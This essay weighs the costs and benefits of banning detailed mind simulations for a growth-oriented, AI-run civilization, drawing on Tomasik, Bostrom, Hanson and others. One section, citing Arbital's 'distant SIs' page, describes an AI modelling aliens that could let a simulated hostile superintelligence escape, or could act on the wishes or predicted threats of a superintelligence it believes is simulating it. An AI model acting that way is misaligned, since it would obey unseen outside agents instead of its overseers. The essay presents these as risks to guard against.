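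An agent that counts only what its choice causes will keep its 3 units, because its choice doesn't affect the other agent's. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter thought this was a mistake when the two agents reason alike. They will reach the same conclusion, so either both help or neither does, and each is 17 units better off if both help. Hofstadter called this way of thinking superrationality. The agents' reasoning need not match perfectly. Let q be how much higher the other agent's chance of helping is if this one helps than if it doesn't. On this view, helping is worthwhile when 20q is more than 3, which means q is above 15 percentage points.

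Oesterheld adds that the universe may be far larger than the part we can see. If so, it probably contains a great many agents who reason this way, with all sorts of values. He argues that to get the full gains from trade, all of them should maximize the same sum,

U = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + …,

where each u measures how good the world is by one agent's values and the weights w are impartial.

Many philosophers reject the first step, because they think an agent should consider only what its choice causes. Others might accept it but doubt that q is large enough. Tomasik considers a related case, in which humanity's failure to colonize space would make it slightly more likely that other civilizations also fail to do so. He expects the correlations between planets to be small and the point to be weak.

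If the argument works, the civilization needs to know what its unseen partners value. Suppose each partner wants either art or wilderness, and it is equally likely that 70% want art or that only 30% do. A gift is worth 20 units to a partner who wants it and nothing to the others, so either gift yields 10 on average. A civilization that found out the true share could choose the more popular gift, which would yield 14. Partners who reason alike would do the same research, so each would also receive 14 instead of 10.

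Here the civilization needs to know what proportion of other civilizations hold particular values. Mistakes about one civilization hardly matter if they cancel out over the whole population. Oesterheld thinks we can already get weak evidence about these values, and wants to leave most of the work to smarter descendants.

### Who would run simulated evolution, and who warns against it

Tomasik imagines a superintelligence that simulates evolution on many kinds of planet to learn what sorts of extraterrestrials exist. Turchin, Batin and colleagues (2019), in *Simulation Typology and Termination Risks*, call such a project a "Fermi simulation" and think any civilization would have a reason to run one, since each has to explain why it sees no others. Tomasik (2016), in *How the Simulation Argument Dampens Future Fanaticism*, also suggests using simulations to study how life begins. He expects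 most simulations to be short, because the computing power needed for one long run is enough for many short ones.

Arbital gives three reasons why an AI might consider other civilizations in great detail. It might suspect that there are hard-to-see aliens near Earth. It might wonder whether its surroundings are a simulation, in which case predicting what it will observe next would mean predicting what the simulators want. The third reason is related to superrationality. Under some decision theories, an agent should choose as though it were deciding the output of its program everywhere that program runs. If aliens might be running copies of the AI, and the AI cares about what happens through those copies, it has to consider how the aliens would respond.

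Eliezer Yudkowsky, who supplied much of Arbital's thinking on mind crime, advises against letting an AI do any of this unless we are extremely confident in its safety. The Arbital page *distant SIs* describes several risks. A simulated superintelligence might be hostile and escape from the simulation. The AI might become convinced that a distant superintelligence is simulating it, and start acting as that superintelligence wishes. It might give in to a threat it had only predicted, or create alien minds while modelling aliens. The page recommends building the first advanced AIs so that they don't think about aliens at all, since no known task for an AI of limited scope requires it.

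In a comment on the same page, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano calls the worry about a simulated hostile superintelligence "really unconcerning" and says that ideas that sound crazy to other researchers need stronger support than this one has. Yudkowsky replies that he is thinking of a very capable AI designed not to use its full abilities, so something smaller inside it without that restraint could be dangerous.

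If Yudkowsky is right, a civilization that cares only about growth has its own reason to accept part of a simulation ban. The ban would not remove all four dangers, because although a hostile mind can escape only if the AI runs a working copy of it, the AI can give in to a predicted threat after working out in general terms what a threatener would do. The warning also applies less over time, because it concerns AIs whose safety nobody has established, and an AI that runs an interstellar civilization would presumably have been shown to be safe or gone wrong already.

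### How much computing it would take

Bostrom (2003), in *Are you living in a computer simulation?*, estimated the computing needed to simulate every thought that human beings have ever had. Bostrom multiplied 100 billion people by 50 years each, by 30 million seconds a year, and by 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁷ operations a second for each brain. The paper gives the result as 10³³ to 10³⁶ operations, but the product is actually 1.5 × 10³⁴ to 1.5 × 10³⁷. For comparison, it cites a rough estimate of 10⁴² operations a second for a computer with the mass of a large planet. Such a machine would need at most 15 millionths of a second of its full capacity, and in a year it could replay human history two trillion times. (The division gives the share of capacity, not the wait. Light alone takes about 40 thousandths of a second to cross a planet the size of Earth.)

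That is only the last chapter of the story. To learn which minds evolve elsewhere, the civilization would have to start much earlier. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, estimated the computing needed to re-run the evolution of nervous systems. They were asking whether engineers could produce human-level AI this way. They estimated that insects have about 10²⁴ neurons between them at any time, raised this to 10²⁵ to allow for other animals, and assumed that the computer must get through a billion years in one. With very simple neurons, at 1,000 operations a second each, this takes

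10²⁵ × 10³ × 10⁹ = 10³⁷ operations a second, for a year.

Their full range is 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴, although their own inputs give a low end of about 10³⁴. Dividing these figures by the capacity of the planet-sized computer gives the following.

| What the computer runs | Level of detail | Time at full capacity |
|---|---|---|
| All human thought | Bostrom's range for one brain | Up to 15 millionths of a second |
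| All human thought | Electrical currents across cell membranes | 1.5 seconds |
| All human thought | Protein concentrations | 4 hours |
| A billion years of nervous systems | Groups of neurons merged | 0.3 seconds |
| A billion years of nervous systems | Very simple neurons | 5 minutes |
| A billion years of nervous systems | Neurons with realistic electrical behaviour | 4 days |
| A billion years of nervous systems | The most detailed neurons considered | 120 years |

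For a civilization with many such computers, nothing in the table is out of reach. The estimates leave out a good deal, however.

Estimates of the computing needed to simulate civilizations should also count the runs in which intelligence never evolves. Every civilization finds that intelligence evolved on its own planet, however rarely that happens, so our existence is poor evidence about the odds. Shulman and Bostrom contrast a world in which intelligence arises on most planets with life and one in which it arises on one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰. If the rate were one in a million, the planet-sized computer, using very simple neurons, would need ten years to produce a single civilization and 10,000 years to produce a thousand. At one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰, it would in practice never produce any, though a million failures in a row would suggest that the true rate is below about three in a million.

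Shulman and Bostrom expect large savings in computation, perhaps 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude, because most natural selection is for traits other than intelligence, such as resistance to parasites. An engineer building an intelligent machine can skip that selection and reward cleverness directly, but someone studying what evolution usually produces can't skip it so freely, because creatures bred for cleverness are a biased sample of those that evolve. It is hard to know in advance what can be left out safely. Parasites, for example, may have a large effect on how animals treat strangers.

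The estimates also leave out the animals' bodies and surroundings. Bostrom argues that the surroundings take little extra computing. The inside of the Earth needs no detail, distant stars need very little, and the program can fill in the microscopic world whenever somebody looks through a microscope. If an inhabitant notices a flaw, the simulators can edit that person's brain or go back a few seconds and try again. In *Probability and consequences of living inside a computer simulation*, Bibeau-Delisle and Brassard (2020) object that this counts only the data reaching people's senses, not the work of calculating the right data. The same reasoning, they say, would make chess easy to solve, because a game has only three possible results.

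Their objection is strongest for the civilizations that matter most here. If a simulated society builds computers, the simulator has to carry out those computers' operations too. Simulating one planet-sized computer operation by operation for a century of use takes about 3 × 10⁵¹ operations, some 200 trillion times the upper figure for all of human thought. Bostrom concedes that simulating even one advanced civilization might take a prohibitive amount of computing power. A simulator could therefore watch many species reach roughly our stage, but not watch them spread across galaxies for a billion years, and the species that spread are the ones it may have to fight or bargain with. It would have to extrapolate to the later stages or model them coarsely, which a ban allows.

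### When they will arrive

Answering some of these questions doesn't require simulated minds. In 2021 Robin Hanson, Daniel Martin, Calvin McCarter and Jonathan Paulson published *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, which models expanding civilizations with only three parameters. Moore (2022), in a review with the same title, considers it a significant advance on the Fermi paradox.

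The model assumes that life has to pass n "hard steps" to become a civilization, and that each step typically takes far longer than a planet lasts. The chance that a planet has passed all of them by time t then grows as tⁿ. With six steps, a planet that stays habitable for twice as long has 2⁶ = 64 times the chance. Most civilizations should therefore appear on planets that last much longer than Earth, and far later than we did. Hanson and colleagues explain our early date by supposing that some civilizations are "loud". These expand, visibly change the space they occupy, and prevent new civilizations from arising there, so any civilization has to arise before space fills up.

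Hanson and colleagues estimated the number of steps from the history of life on Earth, and the rate at which loud civilizations appear by assuming that our date is typical of the dates when they arise. They inferred the expansion speed from the fact that we see none. If a civilization starts a billion light years away and expands at 90% of the speed of light, its first ships arrive only 111 million years after its first light, so we would see nothing for most of the time before they arrive. Aaronson's *Once we can see them, it's too late* explains the empty sky in the same way. Hanson and colleagues conclude that loud civilizations already hold 40 to 50% of the universe's volume, and that we could meet one in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years.

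"If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare" simulates each civilization only as a point that turns into a growing sphere. The model's main weakness is its assumption that humanity appeared at a typical date, since philosophers disagree about when observers may treat themselves as a random sample. Simulating minds would not settle that dispute. It might improve the estimate of n, the number of hard steps in the evolution of advanced life, but a survey of real planets could do that too.

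Estimating how common other civilizations are can take even less computation, since it can be done by drawing random numbers and multiplying them. Anders Sandberg, who co-wrote the 2008 emulation roadmap, and two colleagues did this in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, replacing single guesses with ranges. In their toy example, the chance of a civilization at each star is the product of nine factors, each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 0.2. Using the average of 0.1 for every factor gives one civilization per billion stars, or 100 in a galaxy of 100 billion, which makes an empty galaxy seem all but impossible. Drawing the factors at random many times gives the same average, but the galaxy is empty in about a fifth of the draws, because a few small factors are enough to make the product tiny. With ranges taken from the published literature, the same method gives a large probability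 that there is little or no alien life.

### What they will want

Bargaining and long-distance cooperation with other civilizations depend on their values, while defence depends mostly on dates, speeds and strength. We can learn some things about those values from theory, without simulation. By a standard result in evolutionary biology, a gene for helping others spreads when rB > C, where C is what the helper loses, B is what the other gains, and r measures how much likelier than average the other is to carry the same gene. A gene for giving up 3 so that another gains 4 therefore spreads if the two are exact copies (r = 1) but not if they are full siblings (r = ½). So we can expect beings that multiply by copying themselves to be more generous to their copies than we are to our siblings.

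Tomasik reasons similarly when he guesses that humans are more empathetic than the average civilization. He points out that we seem more empathetic than the average animal, perhaps because of parental care and trade. But he notes that any technological civilization probably has some of the same traits, and that we naturally approve of the morals we grew up with. We have only one example of a civilization, which isn't enough to settle the question.

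An expanding civilization would find more examples of life as it spread. If it surveyed a thousand living worlds, it could count how many had animals, how many of those animals cared for their young, and how many lived in groups. It would not need to simulate these worlds, because their evolution has already happened in full detail. Since the laws of physics appear to be the same everywhere, the results should also hold for regions it can never reach. But it would have the least data on other civilizations. If they are as rare as Hanson and colleagues suggest, it could examine a great many worlds with animals before it found a civilization.

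Surveys and formulas therefore can't show how a species with given instincts develops the values it will hold when it controls galaxies. Simulations of simple agents can show which rules for trade or punishment spread, but not whether creatures that reason would come to care about animals, give up religion, or decide to leave most of space alone, unless researchers build in those possibilities.

In *The Temporal Singularity*, Spigler (2018) proposes running societies of artificial agents with general intelligence faster than real time to study which forms of society stay stable over extremely long periods. Simulating tens to hundreds of agents would need only about 10¹⁸ to 10²¹ operations a second. Spigler thinks it may be fine for the agents to know that they live in a simulation, which would greatly reduce the computing needed to simulate their surroundings. He doubts that they must be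 conscious, but allows that a lasting society might require consciousness. If it does, a ban on simulating minds would also forbid the simulations that answer the question about values.

### Do simulated histories only return their assumptions?

The results of a simulated history depend on the planets, the chemistry and the rules of brain growth that its programmers choose. A sceptic can therefore object that it contains nothing they didn't put in. The usual reply is that they can vary these choices and see what stays the same. In *The Termination Risks of Simulation Science*, the philosopher Preston Greene argues that simulations let researchers ask what would have happened if things had been different, and so separate causes from correlations.

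How good the reply is depends on the results. Suppose intelligent species descend either from herd animals or from solitary hunters, and h is the unknown share that descend from herd animals. If simulated species come to value sharing in 80% of runs that start with herds and 20% of runs that start with hunters, the share of real civilizations that value sharing is

0.8h + 0.2(1 − h),

which could be anything from 20% to 80%. The runs reveal nothing about h, so whoever guesses h has guessed the answer. If the two figures are 82% and 78%, the answer is about 80% whatever h is, and the programmers' ignorance does no harm. In the first case the runs are still useful if a survey of living worlds can measure h, so simulation and observation work better together than either does alone.

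Varying a simulation's inputs tests only the inputs that are varied. If every run uses the same wrong model of how neurons learn, they can all give the same wrong result, just as AI weather models trained on one reconstruction of past weather inherit its errors. Programmers could check whether runs that start from something like the early Earth lead to something like human history, but they already know that history and may have adjusted the program to reproduce it. To test the program properly, they would need to compare its results with a civilization they had not met when they wrote it.

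Simulations may need detailed minds even to establish results that hold across every planet and body. For example, every species that can argue might end up condemning cruelty, wherever it evolved, because arguing leads to that conclusion. A simulation without arguing would not show this. Today's language models can argue, but they learned how from human writing, so if they condemned cruelty, that would be weak evidence about other species. To learn what other civilizations conclude, researchers would need reasoners that had not learned from humans, and would have to decide how much of a mind a reasoner must have.

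This leaves a small part of the research where detailed simulation might be hard to replace, and the results would mainly be used to cooperate with agents out of reach. But some of these agents presumably have suffering-focused values, as some people on Earth do. Oesterheld's argument implies that the civilization should give weight to what these agents want, and they would not want anyone to re-run a billion years of animal life to learn their preferences.

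## What a ban would cost a civilization that values growth

Only a few of these uses would be hard to carry out without detailed simulation, so the loss from a ban depends on how much of a civilization's activity relies on those few. Nobody has measured this, but a rough calculation with invented figures can show which guesses affect the result most.

### Adding up the uses

For each use, let w be the share of the civilization's output that depends on it. Let g be the fraction of that share that disappears when the best substitute replaces detailed simulation. Let k be the share of all resources that the simulations would have used beyond what the substitute needs. The loss from banning that use is then

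w × g − k.

A sensible civilization never runs a simulation that uses up more than it produces, so the loss is never below zero.

| Use | Output that depends on it (w) | Lost with the best substitute (g) | Computing saved (k) | Net loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting people | 4% | 5% | 0.05% | 0.15% |
| Studying minds | 1% | 20% | 0.05% | 0.15% |
| Trusting other agents | 5% | 1% | 0.02% | 0.03% |
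| Learning about other civilizations | 0.5% | 20% | 0.08% | 0.02% |
| Total | | | 0.20% | 0.35% |

The shares in the first column of figures are small because mathematics, physics and most engineering need no models of minds. The 5% for predicting people comes from the job offer to Ines, where a perfect forecast would earn the planner about 3 to 10% more than the best existing predictor. The gap would be wider in new situations, where predictors are weakest. The figure for trust is low because a crude check is enough if it catches five cheats in six. Simulated histories of other civilizations use so much computing that giving them up saves nearly as much as it loses.

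The table omits planning against rivals, because a civilization that makes a mistake there can lose everything, not just a share of its output. The other figures could easily be several times too low, so the comparisons below assume a loss of 1%, about three times the table's total.

### Delay, lower efficiency and rivals

A ban could slow research, so that the civilization starts to expand later. It could make the civilization permanently less productive, as in the table. It could also leave the civilization weaker than a rival that ignores the ban. The value of the future, as a share of its value without the ban, is

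V = (1 − d)(1 − e)(1 − r),

where d is the share of resources lost through delay, e is the loss of efficiency, and r is the added chance of losing everything to a rival. MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, uses a similar product, multiplying the chance that humanity avoids a near-total loss of value by the value of the future if it does.

The simplest growth-oriented values are linear in resources, meaning that twice as many galaxies are twice as good. On those values, delay hardly matters. The expansion of space carries distant galaxies out of reach, and Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calculates that the volume we can still affect shrinks by about one part in 5 billion each year. A thousand-year delay therefore loses one part in 5 million, or a few thousand galaxies out of about 20 billion. Losing 1% would take 50 million years. The proportions are nearly the same for ships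 at any speed between 2% and 100% of the speed of light. (All this assumes the standard model of cosmology, in which the expansion keeps accelerating.)

Ord's figure includes only galaxies that become unreachable, but stars also burn fuel while nobody uses their light. Bostrom (2003, *Utilitas*) accounts for that waste and still concludes that cutting the risk of permanent failure by one percentage point would justify a delay of over 10 million years. At that rate, a thousand-year delay loses at most one part in a million of the future's value.

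By Ord's figure, the thousand-year delay would lose one part in 5 million of what the civilization could otherwise achieve. A permanent 1% loss of efficiency would be 50,000 times as bad, and so would a 1% chance of losing to a rival. So if a thousand years of research into substitutes would reduce the permanent loss by more than the delay loses, the civilization should do the research first. Judged by linear values, a ban that lasted only until good substitutes existed would do almost no harm.

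Delay does harm if a rival uses the time, and how much depends on how far away the rival is. If the rival is a billion light years away and expands at the same speed, a thousand-year delay moves the place where the two civilizations meet by at most 500 light years out of 500 million. If the rival lives on the same planet, a thousand-year head start could let it take everything.

The lost efficiency could also cause a civilization to fall behind a rival. Suppose one civilization observes the ban and grows by 2.9% a year, while its neighbour ignores it and grows by 3%. After a thousand years, the neighbour is about 2.6 times as large. The gap stops widening once both run out of room to grow. One of Saad's scenarios follows this pattern. In 2090, brain emulations become available that can cheaply do any mental work people can do. Some places ban them on ethical grounds or to protect jobs, and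 investment goes to the places that don't. Opposition dwindles, and emulations come to do most of the work nearly everywhere.

The 1% chance of losing to a rival could come from a 10% chance of a decisive conflict with a rival that ignores the ban, if the ban makes winning ten percentage points less likely. Both figures are guesses, and each could be ten times too high or several times too low. If every possible rival has accepted the ban, the chance of losing this way is close to zero. The loss is also smaller if the rival would use the galaxies well. A civilization that considers its rival's future half as good as its own loses only half as much if the rival wins.

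The table suggests that e stays within a few per cent unless the table's figures are badly wrong, but r could be anything from zero to disastrous. Under linear values, the estimate therefore depends most on whether the ban binds everyone who could threaten the civilization.

### Other growth values

Many people who value growth don't value it linearly. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) suggest that giving humans 0.01% of resources and digital minds the rest might be at least 90% as good for ordinary human purposes as giving humans everything, because there would be so much wealth. A simple curve that fits this judgement makes value proportional to resources raised to the power 0.011. On that curve, having 1% fewer resources reduces value by only about 0.01%, but a 1% chance of losing everything reduces expected value by 1%.

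Others have increasing returns. Tomasik gives the example of an agent that values a happy brain in proportion to the square of its size. If this agent loses 1% of its resources, it loses about 2% of the value.

| Values | Thousand-year delay | 1% lower efficiency | 1% chance of losing to a rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear in resources | 0.00002% | 1% | 1% |
| Strongly diminishing returns | Almost nothing | 0.01% | 1% |
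| Value grows with the square of resources | 0.00004% | 2% | 1% |
| Linear, but discounting the future by 3% a year | Almost everything | 1% | Up to 1%, less if the loss comes later |

Discounting future value reverses the ranking of delays and efficiency losses. At 3% a year, a four-month delay is as bad as a permanent 1% loss of efficiency, and a thousand-year delay leaves about a ten-trillionth of the original value.

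People who care mainly about those already alive have a different reason to oppose delay. Bostrom (2026) notes in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that 170,000 people die every day. That is 62 million a year, about 0.75% of the world's population. If a ban postponed a cure for ageing by a year, it would be about as bad for existing people as a 0.75% chance of killing everyone. On linear values, a year's delay loses one part in 5 billion of the attainable value, by Ord's figure.

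Bostrom's paper is about delaying superintelligence, and a simulation ban need not cause such a delay. The ban would postpone only treatments that researchers cannot find without emulations, and an AI-run civilization may cure ageing before it settles other stars. These values therefore count most against a ban that starts early and covers medicine.

### All simulations, or only some

A ban on every detailed mind simulation would be the easiest rule to state, but it would also forbid things that some growth-oriented parties want for their own sake. A digital mind living a pleasant life in a virtual world is a step-by-step computation of a possible mind, just like a simulated patient. Shulman and Bostrom explain that such minds appeal to anyone who wants as much welfare as possible because they could need less energy than a human body, run thousands of times faster and copy themselves at will.

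Bostrom estimated in 2003 that the Virgo Supercluster, the large group of galaxies that includes ours, could support about 10²³ biological humans, and that computers powered by its stars could support around 10³⁸ simulated lives each century, roughly 10¹⁵ times as many. For someone who values growth because it allows more good lives, a ban on all simulated lives would remove nearly 100% of the value of growth, whatever the uses in the table are worth. An egoist who wants only one immortal digital copy of herself would also lose everything.

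A ban limited to simulations that suffer avoids most of this loss. Shulman and Bostrom think that humanity can thrive without creating extremely bad lives, and that a policy acceptable to all sides should limit the mass production of misery even if that leaves humans somewhat worse off. They also suggest that evolution had more reason to make pain intense than pleasure, because a few moments in a fire can end an animal's chances of reproducing, while no single meal improves them nearly as much. Engineers could design digital minds without that imbalance.

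However, a faithful simulation of an evolved mind would reproduce the imbalance. A simulated officer who felt no fear would be a poor guide to what a frightened officer does, and a simulated history without dying animals would not be the history researchers wanted. The narrower ban still rules out uses in which accurate prediction depends on distress, but it allows happy digital people, emulated volunteers who are comfortable throughout, and probably much of the work on trust.

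The third option is to grant licences for demonstrated need, as the ethics committee in Tomasik's example does for painful training and EU authorities do for animal research. In that example, the company does substantially less painful training but keeps its most important uses of it.

Licences are valuable if a few runs account for most of the usefulness. Suppose, to invent another figure, that one simulation in a thousand accounts for half of the net loss in the table, perhaps by training surrogates that then answer billions of questions. Licensing only those would halve the loss, from 0.35% to about 0.18%, and still prevent 99.9% of the simulations. On linear values, the committee could also spend a century on one application and lose only about one part in 50 million, even if all expansion waited for the decision. It could use the century to try every substitute first, which would help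 with applicants who exaggerate their needs. This wouldn't work for a planner in the middle of a war, who can't wait for a committee.

Tomasik compares algorithms that contain suffering to pollution. Regulators often charge for pollution instead of forbidding it, and a similar charge on each simulation would let anyone who paid run one. It would remove the simulations that are barely worth running and leave the most useful ones. But somebody would have to put a price on suffering, which is what the two sides disagree about.

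### Recognizing a person

All of these rules need a way to tell which programs are minds. In *Nonperson Predicates*, Yudkowsky proposes a test that outputs 1 for every program that is a person and either 0 or 1 for any other program. An output of 0 therefore means that the program is certainly not a person, and 1 means only that it might be. The designers don't have to know what consciousness is, as long as they can recognize some programs that lack it. Yudkowsky admits he has only trivial versions of such a test.

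Arbital's *Nonperson predicate* describes a trivial test that clears rocks as nonpersons and treats everything else as a possible person. This test never clears a person by mistake, but a civilization that obeyed it could not run any useful program. A better test has to clear enough programs to build a capable AI and let that AI predict people.

Suppose a test clears the crude predictor of Ines's choice, which is right 65 times in 100, but not the better one, which is right 90 times in 100. The planner then falls 15 units short of what a detailed simulation would achieve, instead of 2.5. If the same happened with every prediction about people, g in the first row of the table would rise sixfold, from 5% to 30%, and the total loss from the ban would rise from 0.35% to 1.35%, although the rule had not changed.

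Designers could reduce the loss by adding more tests. A program may run if any one of the tests outputs 0, so each new test lets through additional useful programs, but it also adds a risk of clearing a program that is a person. With a hundred tests, each with an independent 0.1% chance of clearing some such program, the chance that at least one does so is nearly 10%.

Pressure to predict well also makes the test's errors worse. Arbital warns that an AI under this pressure might tend to find the loopholes in any test. Suppose that an AI considers a million models of Ines that are all people, and the test wrongly clears ten of them, or one in 100,000. If models that are people predict best, the AI will choose one of those ten, so a test that is rarely wrong about random programs will almost certainly be wrong about the model the AI uses.

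One commenter on Yudkowsky's post pointed out that the test restricts which programs the AI runs, not which possibilities it may consider. This makes the test less burdensome, because the planner can still suspect that Ines made a secret promise to her father and reason about what would follow, as long as it doesn't run a model of her that fails the test.

### Substitutes that may be minds

A substitute for a detailed simulation prevents no suffering if it is itself a mind that suffers. Yudkowsky argues that replacing neurons with coarser entries, such as "afraid" or "trusts her employer", might not remove this danger, because the entries are still part of the computation and the whole system of interacting entries may still be sentient.

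Using less computing per simulation can make this worse. Suppose an emulation is certainly a mind, while a rich model of beliefs and goals has a 1% chance of being one and needs a millionth of the computing. If the civilization runs as many models as it would have run emulations, the expected number of minds falls to a hundredth. But if it uses as much computing as the emulations would have needed, it runs a million models in place of each emulation, and the expected number of minds rises ten-thousandfold. A civilization that uses rich models to search through possible plans might well do this, because a larger search gives it better plans.

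Suffering reducers would have no reason to make concessions for a ban with that result. They could insist that it also cover the rich models, but the growth-oriented side would then lose more, as it would with an over-cautious test. A cap on total computing for models of people might suit both sides better, because the civilization could choose which models to run under the cap. It would have to be low enough to prevent the ten-thousandfold increase.

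### What the suffering reducers can offer

Tomasik suggests that each side's share in a compromise should reflect its chance of winning if they kept fighting. In his example of two evenly matched factions, each side gets 60 points by settling, compared with an expected 50 from fighting. He illustrates the gains from settling with a curve on which the stronger side gets 100 − x²/100 points when the weaker side gets x. The stronger side loses only 1 point when the weaker side goes from 0 to 10, but loses 17 when the weaker side goes from 80 to 90.

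Tomasik also considers a contest in which one side has an 80% chance of winning and the other 20%. The mathematician John Nash's standard bargaining rule selects the division that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains over fighting. Here the weaker side gets about 34 points, a gain of about 14, and the stronger side gets about 88, a gain of about 8.

Suppose that without a deal, the suffering reducers would have a chance s of winning control or stopping the expansion. The growth-oriented side would then expect 1 − s of the full value it could have had. If a simulation ban would reduce that full value by a share c, and the suffering reducers would stop competing in return, the growth-oriented side would get 1 − c. It should accept the ban if c is less than s.

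If s is 1%, the growth-oriented side should accept a ban that takes away 0.35% of its points, because it gets 99.65 instead of an expected 99. With the over-cautious test, the ban takes away 1.35%, so it should refuse. The two cases differ only in how many harmless models the test rules out.

In exchange for a ban, the suffering reducers give up their chance of controlling stars and planets. If c is larger than s, they can still bargain for a narrower ban, starting with simulations that are barely worth running. If they have no chance of influencing events, they have nothing to trade, although they might still persuade people. Tomasik warns that a small movement that may grow should not settle early for too little, much as the founders of a young company may regret selling it for too little.

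Among growth-oriented parties, those that mainly want resources would lose little from a total ban, while those that want to create happy simulated people could lose nearly everything. The second group would demand compensation from their allies or insist on a ban that covers only suffering. An agent whose value grows with the square of its resources might not bargain at all. It would value a guaranteed half of all resources only a quarter as much as the whole, so it would prefer a 50% chance of winning everything.

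### Checking at the speed of light

A deal is worth little to the suffering reducers if they can't tell whether the other side is keeping it. Tomasik imagines a congress at the centre of the Virgo Supercluster, which is 110 million light years across. The most distant delegates, sent as radio signals, would take 55 million years to arrive, and the decisions would take as long to get back. A round of talks within a single galaxy like ours would take about 100,000 years.

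Distance makes some checks impossible. Ord points out that a ship can travel only half as far if it has to report home. Half the radius encloses an eighth of the volume, so Earth could never receive news from the outer seven-eighths of the region we can affect. After about 150 billion years, our group of galaxies will be cut off from all the others.

Inspectors would not solve the problem either. Tomasik asks what would stop whoever controls a distant galaxy from destroying them, and who would punish the attack. Even if no one interferes with it, a telescope can show that a computer is using a star's light but not what it is computing. He thinks a mixture of factions in every galaxy would work better, because they could watch one another. He thinks the terms would be easiest to settle before the first probes leave, when the parties could agree on a single set of instructions for all of them.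 This would require the AI in the probes to keep its goals for billions of years, which he considers very hard to achieve.

Undetected cheating would hurt the suffering reducers more than the growth-oriented side. A colony that breaks the ban beyond everyone's reach can't use what it learns to attack the rest, so the growth-oriented side loses little. The suffering reducers lose what they bargained for, which makes them less willing to give up stars for a ban.

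Saad's estimates suggest that a universal ban is unlikely and that people may well run simulations containing conscious minds without realizing it. He gives a probability of about 60% that large simulations of this kind become feasible, provided that nothing halts technological progress in the next century. If they become feasible, he puts the chance that people run them on a large scale intentionally at about 60%, and the chance that people do so without believing that the simulations contain conscious minds at about 40%. These chances overlap because people could do both. He gives a 25% chance that nobody runs them on a large scale, including 5 points for a universal ban.

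Together, they imply a 45% chance that conscious simulations are run on a large scale, and only a 3% chance that a universal ban prevents them. They also imply that, if such simulations become feasible, there is about a 15% chance that people run them only unwittingly. In those cases, a ban that everyone obeyed in good faith would change nothing unless it came with a reliable test. (These are one philosopher's judgements, and an AI-run civilization might be better than we are at recognizing minds or at keeping agreements.)

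### The case that the ban is cheap

The best reason to expect a small loss is that a patient civilization can study real people slowly instead of simulating them. Much of the appeal of simulating a society is that it is fast and lets researchers try many versions. But a civilization with linear values could watch real communities of willing people for a thousand years, on a thousand planets if it wanted variety, and lose one part in 5 million. If it watched for a million years, it would lose one part in 5,000. It could also take that long to test substitutes before deciding whether it needed anything more detailed.

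People who value growth may also gain directly from the ban, since few who want a large and flourishing future are indifferent to suffering. MacAskill, who writes mainly about making good futures better, estimates in draft work that bad things like suffering deserve 4 to 10 times as much weight as good things like happiness. Suppose that without the ban, 0.1% of all resources would have gone to simulated minds as miserable as other minds are happy. Preventing them would then be worth 0.4% to 1% of the value of the future, more than the 0.35% the ban takes away. If people who value growth weigh suffering this way, the suffering reducers might not have to offer them anything in return for the ban.

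### The case that the ban is dear

The table may badly underestimate the value of studying minds. It assumes that 1% of output depends on that research, but a civilization's choice of values and institutions affects everything it does. MacAskill thinks that if humanity survives this century, the future will probably be less than 10% as good as the best we could feasibly achieve. Saad suggests using simulations to "look before we leap" when choosing a path. If simulated societies showed a civilization how to raise its future from 10% to 12% of the best, a ban that prevented this would deprive it of a sixth of the value it could have had, nearly fifty times the total in the table. Patiently observing real communities might teach the same lessons, but researchers can't restart a real community to find out why it failed.

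A ban could do the most damage when a rival is nearby, because waiting is no help there either. Tomasik points out that a superintelligent civilization might simulate vast numbers of its own possible futures as well as its enemies' moves. In a new kind of war, it would have no records from which to train a model that needs less computation, and it couldn't take a thousand years to study the war. If detailed simulation raised its chance of survival by one percentage point, giving it up would be as bad on linear values as a 50-million-year delay. An exception for defence would remove most of that loss, but it would permit the simulated battles that Tomasik worries about.
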